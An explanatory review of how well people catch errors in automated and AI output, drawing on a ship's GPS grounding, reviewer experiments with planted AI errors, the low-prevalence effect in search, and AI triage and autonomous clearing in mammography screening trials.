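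About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and, on this ship, did not correct for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's software didn't check whether the receiver had marked its data as invalid, so it kept steering by that data. No one on the bridge noticed the problem for about 34 hours.

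The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour as a check, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that fed the automated display, so the two always agreed. An alarm meant to catch bad position data did not sound, because it compared two estimates that both relied on the same speed and heading. A separate radio navigation system on board gave the correct position where the ship ran aground.

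An accident report like this one can establish that a kind of failure is possible. Here, several trained officers on successive watches failed to notice that a trusted system had stopped working, although the evidence was available. The report can also explain how a required check became useless. Earlier GPS problems had set off the position alarm, so the officers had some reason to expect an alarm if the system failed. These details would be hard to discover in a 40-minute experiment.

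The report on the ship's grounding can't show how often crews miss such failures, because there would have been no accident to investigate if a crew had spotted the loose cable and reconnected it. The report would look the same whether crews catch 99 out of 100 such failures or only one.

It is also hard to tell how much the GPS's reliability contributed to the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the officers "may have believed" they no longer needed two independent sources of position, because the GPS had worked well enough for three and a half years. But the Board also blamed poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on several warning signs. He told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, and he did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then discoloured water ahead. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero instead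 of the usual 3 metres, at which it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Nobody can repeat the voyage with a less reliable GPS to see whether the officers would have checked it more carefully.

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticises the Board for concentrating on automation and almost ignoring basic navigation. If that criticism is right, the officers might have run aground with older equipment too. The Board also drew on laboratory research, including the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, to explain the officers' behaviour. Its explanation therefore does not independently confirm that the laboratory results apply at sea.

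## Experiments in which people review AI output with known errors

Researchers can measure how well people check AI output by showing them output with known errors and counting how many they catch. Researchers can also vary the AI's accuracy to test directly whether people check a more accurate AI less closely.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

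One group of recruiters worked without AI. Two groups received recommendations from AIs that were right about 75% and 85% of the time, respectively. A fourth group had an AI that made no mistakes, though the instructions described it as correct in "more than 99% of instances". All recruiters first judged four applications alone. They then judged eight more with feedback on their answers, using their group's AI if it had one. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

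The figures below add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the idea that people check a more reliable AI less. But recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI took about as long as those with no AI, and those with the flawless AI were no faster, so there is no sign that time drops further as accuracy rises above 85%. Recruiters in all groups also clicked to open parts of an application about equally often.

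The rise in the share of recommendations followed is harder to interpret, because people agree more often with a better AI even if they ignore it. Someone who was right 72% of the time and never looked at the recommendations would still match the flawless AI in 72% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would match the AI that was right 75% of the time in about 61% of cases. The recruiters matched the flawless AI in 85% of cases and the 75% AI in 53%, a much wider gap, so they were responding to the AI's quality.

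Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one, but the evidence is weak. The share of correct decisions was one percentage point lower with the better AI, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, those with the better AI scored about 7.2 and those with the worse one about 7.4, a borderline difference (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

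Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. He also points out that each group's instructions described its AI differently. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Eight practice applications were too few to show the difference, since the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the weaker one 2. The recruiters therefore probably formed their ideas about their AI mostly from the instructions, and it is unclear whether they reacted to the percentages or to the wording.

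### What the flawless AI reveals about false alarms

The recruiters with the flawless AI overrode about 15% of its recommendations, and every override was a mistake. If reviewers overrode the same share of correct outputs from an AI with a 1% error rate, they would add far more errors than they could remove. These recruiters had no AI errors to catch, so their results can't be used to estimate hit rates near 100% accuracy.

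Reviewers in other jobs may object less often than these recruiters did, because Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters to make their own decisions with an AI's help rather than to look for its errors, and an application gives only limited evidence of someone's mathematical ability. Experience did not prevent needless overrides. The flawless AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points among the more experienced recruiters and by 17 among the less experienced.

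The published results do not include hit rates for the two imperfect AIs, but they can be roughly calculated from the averages. Recruiters with the 85% AI overrode 26 of every 100 recommendations and were about 11 points less accurate than the AI. This implies that they corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 correct recommendations. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% AI caught nearly 24 of its 25 errors. That is hard to believe, since recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the averages are not a reliable basis for comparing the two hit rates.

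### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how much incorrect suggestions mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram findings. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

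The radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

These figures may understate how often the radiologists noticed an error, because a radiologist who rejected the suggested grade could still choose another incorrect one. The comparison also doesn't show how well they would have graded the same mammograms without a suggestion. Still, the drop is very large, and ten correct suggestions gave them little reason to trust the system. An AI that is wrong a quarter of the time will get ten in a row right about once in 18 attempts. People may therefore need very little experience with an AI before they trust it enough to accept its errors, or the radiologists may have trusted it that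 much from the start.

Some software marks suspicious spots on an image instead of grading it, and its dangerous errors are the targets it leaves unmarked. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that influence the low-prevalence effect. Signal detection theory predicts how marks should change a search. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a cancer, and the software marks 90 of those along with 495 healthy images. Then 15% of the marked images show a cancer, compared with only 0.1% of the unmarked ones.

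| | Cancers | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked by the software** | 90 | 44 | 74 |
| **Left unmarked** | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | 100 | 49 | 76 |

The table assumes an ideal reader with d′ = 3 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad. The marks help her find far more cancers overall, but she becomes more likely to miss the ones the software missed. An experiment therefore shows that people rely too much on the software only if they overlook more unmarked targets than this kind of calculation predicts, not just more than they would in an unaided search.

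### Patient messages and school grades

Many doctors now start from an AI draft when answering patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review such drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

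Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. In the experiments where people supervised automated searches, by contrast, they overlooked the automation's misses far more often than its false alarms. A physician who knows what a good answer should contain may know what to look for, even when nothing on the page points to it. The AI models that Fox and colleagues tested as checkers of clinical notes were much worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts.

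In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 for one student exercise. The grade was always wrong. Some exercises had four of five answers correct and deserved an 8, while others had only one correct and deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the right grade was easy to work out. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and half that an AI had.

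A teacher who left the grade at 5 would be 3 points off. When the proposed grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were still off by an average of 1.4 points if the proposal was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, teachers were about 1.9 points off under both labels, with no reliable difference between them.

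The AI label therefore accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. Teachers left almost half of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. But not all of the remaining gap comes from overlooking the error, because a teacher may see that only one answer is correct and still give a 4 out of kindness. Goulas and colleagues report average gaps, which don't show how many teachers noticed the mistake.

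Goulas and colleagues did find a possible reason for the label's effect on harsh grades. Teachers who rated the grader's ability more highly were more likely to let a low grade stand. They treat this evidence as suggestive because the teachers gave these ratings after grading the exercise.

### Recognising an error without changing a rating

In some jobs, a reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied 12 people with teaching experience who rated 12 educational videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first worked alone. Later they saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

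Dong and colleagues changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis, excluding cases where the right score was unclear or the error could not be checked from the video alone. In the instructions, they warned raters that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, so the raters could tell wrong scores from right ones, but not very well. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

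Raters revised their own score in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own ratings. Usually they had no reason to change them, since a rater who has already given a video a 4 and rejects the AI's 2 can keep the 4. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved toward a planted error.

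In the video study, an overlooked error did no harm unless the rater also changed her own score to match it. But when a physician edits an AI's draft, any error she leaves in goes to the patient, so the same hit rate of 44% would let more than half of the errors through.

### Hit rates when errors are common

The table also includes the experiment by Mishra and colleagues on used-car prices, described at the beginning. The hit rates are not fully comparable because catching an error meant choosing the right grade in one study and disagreeing with a score in another.

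| Study | Reviewers | Task | AI error prevalence | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | Professional recruiters | Choosing applicants to interview | 0%, 15% or 25% | No reliable figure |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | Grading mammograms | 30%, after ten correct cases | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians | Editing replies to patients | – | About 33% |
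| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | Correcting one grade | 100% (a single case) | No hit rate; 36% to 54% of the average error removed |
| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | Checking scores for videos | About 25% | 44% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 participants | Judging used-car prices | 25% | About 39% |

In every experiment for which the table gives both an error rate and a hit rate, the AI was wrong at least a quarter of the time, far more often than a near-perfect AI would be.

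People checking near-perfect AI probably have lower hit rates than those in the table, because of the low-prevalence effect. The searchers in Fleck and Mitroff's study raised their criterion by about 0.4 when prevalence fell from 10% to 2%. If the video raters did the same and their sensitivity stayed constant, their hit rate would fall from 44% to about 29%. A drop in prevalence from 25% to 1% is larger, so the criterion could shift more.

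If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the share of the raters' objections that were justified would fall from about 59% to about 4%, even if their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

People in these experiments also have unusual reasons to expect errors. The video raters were told to verify the AI's scores instead of copying them. Such warnings seem to matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants told about possible AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. When errors are common, people may even find it easier to recognise a faulty output than a sound one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, and they judged tasks with errors more accurately than tasks without them.

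The table's hit rates might not overstate how often people would catch rarer errors, because the radiologists may already have treated the system as highly reliable after its ten correct suggestions. If people already trust an AI that much, making its errors rarer can't reduce their checking much further.

People may not stay alert even when errors are frequent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Participants who saw the AI's answers adopted the incorrect ones more often than not. The most helpful form of assistance raised participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but made no significant difference on the questions the AI got wrong.

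Planted errors may also differ from the errors a very good AI would make. Dong and colleagues used only errors of two points or more that a rater could confirm from the video. If a better AI's remaining errors are smaller or harder to check, reviewers will catch fewer of them even if rarity has no effect. But researchers can also choose errors that are more misleading than natural ones, and the experiment then underestimates how well reviewers catch natural errors.

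The hit rate could be higher or lower in real working conditions. The Greek teachers graded an imaginary student's work in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. A teacher who grades her own class knows the students and has to answer for the result, so she may check more carefully. But she may also have ninety other exercises to grade that evening, which could make her less careful.

Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy, which doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because a better AI makes different mistakes as well as fewer mistakes. A cleaner experiment would show two groups of reviewers the same planted errors, with three correct outputs for every error in one group and 99 in the other.

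## Cancer screening and radiology in practice

Evans and colleagues came close to running this cleaner experiment in a hospital, with cancers in place of AI errors. They gave radiologists the same mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in a clinic where cancer was rare and in a laboratory session where half of the cases had it.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

A radiologist on the team picked 100 cases, 50 from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 50 from women who had stayed free of it for at least two years. Some of the cancer cases were mammograms from a year or two before the diagnosis, which a radiologist had passed as normal although the tumour was visible in hindsight. Over nine months, the team added the cases to the ordinary workload of a breast screening service under invented names. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer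 from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported that an added case seemed out of place. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers missed** | 30% | 12% |
| **Healthy cases reported as abnormal** | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in false alarms might be. The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

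The radiologists' criterion, calculated with the signal detection formulas, was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so they demanded more evidence when cancer was rare. Their d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, but 50 cancers are too few to confirm that difference. According to signal detection theory, a reader with similar d′ and fixed views about how bad each kind of mistake is should raise the criterion by almost 3 when the prevalence of cancer drops from 50% to 1%. The radiologists' criterion was only about 0.4 higher in the clinic, perhaps because they kept many of their clinical habits in the laboratory.

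The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their reports would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have reduced the radiologists' motivation, so it can't explain why they missed fewer cancers there. But it could have changed their criterion. A false alarm in the clinic means calling a healthy woman back for more tests, whereas one in the laboratory has no consequences for patients, so a reader there can report every doubtful spot. That alone would produce fewer misses and more false alarms, which is the pattern in the table.

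The readers differed too, since only six of the 14 radiologists took part in the laboratory session. When the team counted only the clinic cases that those six had read, it found the same pattern, though with less statistical power. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised the miss rate in the laboratory. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes how people become worse at detecting faint signals during a long session.

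A comparison that changed only prevalence would be very hard to arrange. Radiologists would notice if cancer suddenly appeared in even 10% of their screening cases. In a laboratory comparison with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence, each reader would have to review 5,000 mammograms.

Wolfe suggests that perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening are missed because cancer is rare. He notes that the 30% miss rate in the clinic falls within the usual screening estimate of 20% to 30%. His suggestion depends on prevalence explaining the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory. Radiologists who used their laboratory criterion in the clinic to catch those cancers would also call back more healthy women.

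Screening radiologists may be looking for any suspicious finding, not only cancer. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, about 0.5% of screening images might show cancer, but 5% to 10% of cases might contain something suspicious enough to need more tests. A radiologist therefore has something to report fairly often. Someone who checks near-perfect AI may find errors less often, and so could lose the habit of objecting more completely than a radiologist would.

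### Why other reader studies found little or no effect

David Gur and his colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence made no difference to radiologists' performance in a laboratory. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Like d′, AUC doesn't depend on the reader's criterion, so a reader can miss many more cancers without any change in AUC. The 2003 result is therefore compatible with the team's 2008 reanalysis of the data, which found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. As Evans and colleagues note, the shift fits a change in criterion.

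Other studies kept the images the same and changed what radiologists expected. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two experiments by Reed and colleagues in which 22 experienced radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Before each reading, the researchers usually told them that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. The radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told that 9 were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 22 were.

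Looking longer did not clearly improve accuracy. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found that readers looked longer when they expected higher prevalence, but found no difference in accuracy. However, the lowest prevalence that Reed's radiologists expected was 30%, far higher than in screening. With only 15 abnormal images, a study could also miss a moderate change in the share that readers detect.

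One experiment with much rarer targets conflicts with the low-prevalence effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had ten radiologists and a group of novices look for three kinds of lesion, whose prevalence ranged from 2% to 40%. The novices missed all three kinds about equally often, while the radiologists missed the most common kind most often. In the tool searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed the rarest kind most often. The radiologists may have looked harder for lesions they considered more dangerous, regardless of how common they were. A session of 500 images also contained only about ten of the rarest lesions.

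The studies disagree less than they first appear to, because they used different measures and mostly did not test targets as rare as cancer is in screening. Evans and colleagues provide the only direct clinical comparison here, but their estimate of 30% comes from 50 readings, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points in either direction.

### How AI triage changes prevalence

AI can change the cancer prevalence that radiologists face by sorting mammograms before anyone reads them. In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the share of cancers detected (the hit rate), not d′, and "specificity" means the share of healthy people correctly cleared. Suppose an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity sorts the mammograms of 100,000 women, 500 of whom have cancer. It flags 450 women with cancer and 4,975 healthy women, and clears everyone else.

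The table's last column gives a rough estimate of how many cancers a single reader would miss. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the miss rate rose by 18 percentage points when prevalence fell fiftyfold, or about 11 points for each tenfold fall. The estimate assumes that this trend continues and that the reader treats each group as a separate queue.

| | Exams | Cancers | Frequency of cancer | Cancers the reader might miss |
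|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No triage** | 100,000 | 500 | 1 in 200 | 166 |
| **Flagged, 90% sensitivity** | 5,425 | 450 | 1 in 12 | 91 |
| **Cleared, 90% sensitivity** | 94,575 | 50 | 1 in 1,892 | 22 |
| **Flagged, 98% sensitivity** | 5,465 | 490 | 1 in 11 | 98 |
| **Cleared, 98% sensitivity** | 94,535 | 10 | 1 in 9,454 | 5 |

Triage makes it easier for the reader to stay alert in the flagged queue, where about 8% of exams show cancer, and harder in the cleared queue. On these assumptions, the reader misses 44% of the cancers in the cleared queue if the AI's sensitivity is 90%, and 51% if it is 98%. But the total number of missed cancers falls from 166 without triage to 113 at 90% sensitivity and 103 at 98%, because most cancers are in the flagged queue, where the reader expects to find them. The true benefit could be smaller, because the cancers that an AI clears are probably fainter than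 average and a reader might miss more of them whatever their prevalence.

Real screening data show a similar split. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* analysed 99,489 exams from the Norwegian screening programme, each given a risk score from 1 to 10 by an AI. The 55,150 exams with scores of 1 to 5 contained 15 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or about one cancer per 3,700 exams.

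A software update can make cancer even rarer in the low-risk queue. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%, so the share with lower scores fell by about half, from 12.9% to 6.5%. If the number of exams with lower scores stayed about the same, a radiologist reading them would see cancer about half as often after the update.

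### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams with risk scores of 1 to 9, and two read exams with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

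Cancer was far more common in the high-risk queue. Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of study notes on the 2023 interim results, lists 208 cancers among 2,875 exams with a score of 10, or about one in 14. The other 92% of exams had lower scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an interim detection rate of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, which implies about 244 cancers in all. That leaves about 36 in the low-risk queue, where only one radiologist read each exam, a rate of roughly one cancer per 1,000 exams.

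The latest results concern interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard-reading group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

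The counts behind these percentages are a reason for caution about the improvement in sensitivity. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers raises the measured sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers.

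MASAI shows that this way of working did well as a whole, including the low-risk queue, where cancers are rare. It can't isolate the effect of that rarity on radiologists, because those reading low-risk exams also have the AI's help and no second reader. A further analysis may come closer. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team is running the same AI on the control group's exams. The team can then compare how radiologists in the two groups handled exams with similar scores. If those in the AI group missed more cancers on low-risk exams, rarity could be one reason, but so could the lack of a second reader.

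### Reading times and alerts in Germany

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists could see which exams the AI had tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each exam, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 56.7% of exams as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of those exams unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

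Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams with the normal tag, 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net exams. Radiologists may have read the tagged exams faster because of the tag, or because normal exams are easier to read. The software could measure reading time only when radiologists used the AI viewer, so these times can't be compared with those for similar exams read without seeing the tag. The 99 seconds may reflect difficult images as well as time spent reconsidering a decision.

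Cancer was common among the cases that triggered alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 9% of the alerts they saw therefore flagged a cancer, and the true share may be higher, because radiologists may have rejected some correct alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other radiologist on the case might have caught some of them.

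Cancer was rare among exams with the normal tag. In the group where at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, the AI rated 154,891 exams as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of those women, about one in 7,700. Where neither radiologist used it, the AI rated 107,164 exams as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers, about one in 4,300. If the two sets of women were alike, radiologists with the AI viewer found only a little over half as many cancers as they should have, which is consistent with the tag making them less careful.

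But the difference is only borderline statistically significant, and radiologists did not choose their viewer at random. Some used the AI viewer for exams with the normal tag and switched to other software for the rest. A radiologist who noticed something odd on an exam tagged normal also had a reason to switch, because for part of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once. This would have moved some cancers from one group to the other. Even if relaxed reading explains the whole gap, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

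After adjusting for which radiologists read each exam and how the AI rated it, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). About the same share of women were recalled for more tests. Measuring interval cancers will require two to three years of follow-up. PRAIM can't isolate the effect of prevalence on readers either, since radiologists chose when to use the AI and the tag changed their expectations and their way of working.

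### Exams that no radiologist reads

A programme could stop having people read the low-risk queue if hardly any of those exams show cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose exams the AI had rated as normal, and 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer. Without human reading, the programme would have avoided the other 1,885 recalls but missed those 20 cancers at screening. It would also have saved reading time. At the study's average of 39 seconds per normal exam, one radiologist would read for about 84 hours for each cancer found, and every exam had two readers.

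Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared all of these exams on its own. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Programmes have to decide whether the few extra cancers detected justify the additional recalls and reading.

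Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a clinical trial with 31,301 women. They compared ordinary double reading with an AI strategy on the same mammograms. In the AI strategy, exams that the AI classified as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI used in the trial, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and increased cancer detection by 15.2%.

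Because the trial applied both strategies to every woman, differences between the women can't explain the result. The ordinary readers could also find cancers that the AI had missed. But the radiologists in the AI strategy read cases with a higher prevalence of cancer and had the AI's help, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

On September 2, 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal screening exams without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM, the main study behind the certification, tested AI-supported double reading, not reporting without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read every exam that the AI does not clear, MedTech Dive reports. Certification makes the software's autonomous mode available, but each country's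 screening guidelines determine whether programmes can adopt it.

Vara's software replaces the reader of each cleared exam with a system that monitors the AI's overall performance. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), this system tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection, recall rates and other signals at each site. If these signals move outside set limits, the system can stop automatic clearing and return all exams to radiologists. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, though The Next Web reports that the requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

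Monitoring of this kind may detect a broken scanner quickly, but it will be slow to detect a small rise in missed cancers. The median PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months. At the study's average rates, the AI would rate about 23,000 of their exams as normal, and radiologists reading those exams would find about four cancers. If the AI began to miss twice as many cancers, the site would have only about four more to notice, and without a human reader they would be found later, if at all.

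Other programmes still have a person read low-risk scans. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a trial with nearly 700,000 women that will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. A person will still read every scan, but for most scans that person would work alone on cases in which cancer is very rare. This approach therefore relies more on people staying alert than automatic clearing does.

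### Misses that nobody discovers

Screening programmes can count the cancers they find and the women they recall, but they can't directly count the cancers they miss. Wolfe writes that an undetected cancer can "walk out of the clinic", and staff there may never learn of the mistake. The detection rate is also a poor substitute for a miss rate, because it varies with how many women have cancer.

Some interval cancers were missed at screening, but many were not visible then. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancer. These reviewers judged that the original readers had potentially missed 37 of the cancers (31%) and saw no sign of the other 82, even in hindsight. If the same share applied to the AI group in MASAI,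 only about 25 of its 82 interval cancers would be possible reading errors. With numbers this small, an effect of rarity on readers could easily go undetected.

Hindsight also affects the count, because missing a faint shadow looks more like an oversight to someone who knows that it became a tumour. Evans and colleagues cite reviews in which the estimated share of missed cancers ranged from 10% to 35%, partly depending on whether the reviewers knew where a cancer had later appeared.

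Longer follow-up uncovers more cancers, which lowers readers' measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* analysed 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up and found a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first human reader and 54.1% for Google's AI. These figures are not directly comparable with the 74% to 81% in MASAI, which measured a whole screening process with about two years of follow-up. More slow-growing cancers appear over 39 months, and some of those counted as misses were probably too small to see at first.

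A slow-growing cancer that a radiologist overlooks may stay hidden until the next screening. If a radiologist finds it then, it counts as a detection in that round, and without long follow-up the earlier miss never enters the statistics. Estimates of the AI's errors are also affected, because the 15 cancers with low scores in the Norwegian data include only those that radiologists found at screening and exclude any that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked.

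Inserting known cancers into the clinical workload avoids most of these problems. Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could use it routinely to check the quality of their reading. None of the AI trials has measured how much more often radiologists miss cancers when they expect to find nothing. A programme could measure this by inserting the same cancers into its low-risk queue and its ordinary workload.

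## When the reviewer and the AI fail on the same cases

Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewer misses about 10% of errors. Only about 0.1% of outputs will still be wrong after review, provided the reviewer is as good at spotting errors in the cases the AI gets wrong as in all the others. But a blurred scan or an ambiguous sentence can mislead both the AI and the reviewer, and then many more errors remain after review.

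### Why multiplying the two failure rates is wrong

In a hypothetical example, an AI handles 100,000 cases, of which 90% are easy and 10% are hard for both the AI and its reviewer.

| | Cases | AI's error rate | AI's errors | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| **Hard** | 10,000 | 9.1% | 910 | 60% | 546 |
| **All** | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 55% | 550.5 |

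Averaged over all cases, the reviewer's miss rate is 10.5%. Multiplying that by the AI's 1% error rate gives an expected rate of 0.105%, or 105 in 100,000 outputs with an error the reviewer misses. The true rate is about 0.55%, more than five times as high. The reviewer misses 55% of the AI's errors because 91% of them are in hard cases.

An organisation that tests its reviewers with planted errors could easily be misled in this way. If it plants the errors in outputs chosen at random, nine out of ten will be in easy cases, and the reviewer will catch almost 90% of the planted errors but only 45% of the errors that the AI actually makes.

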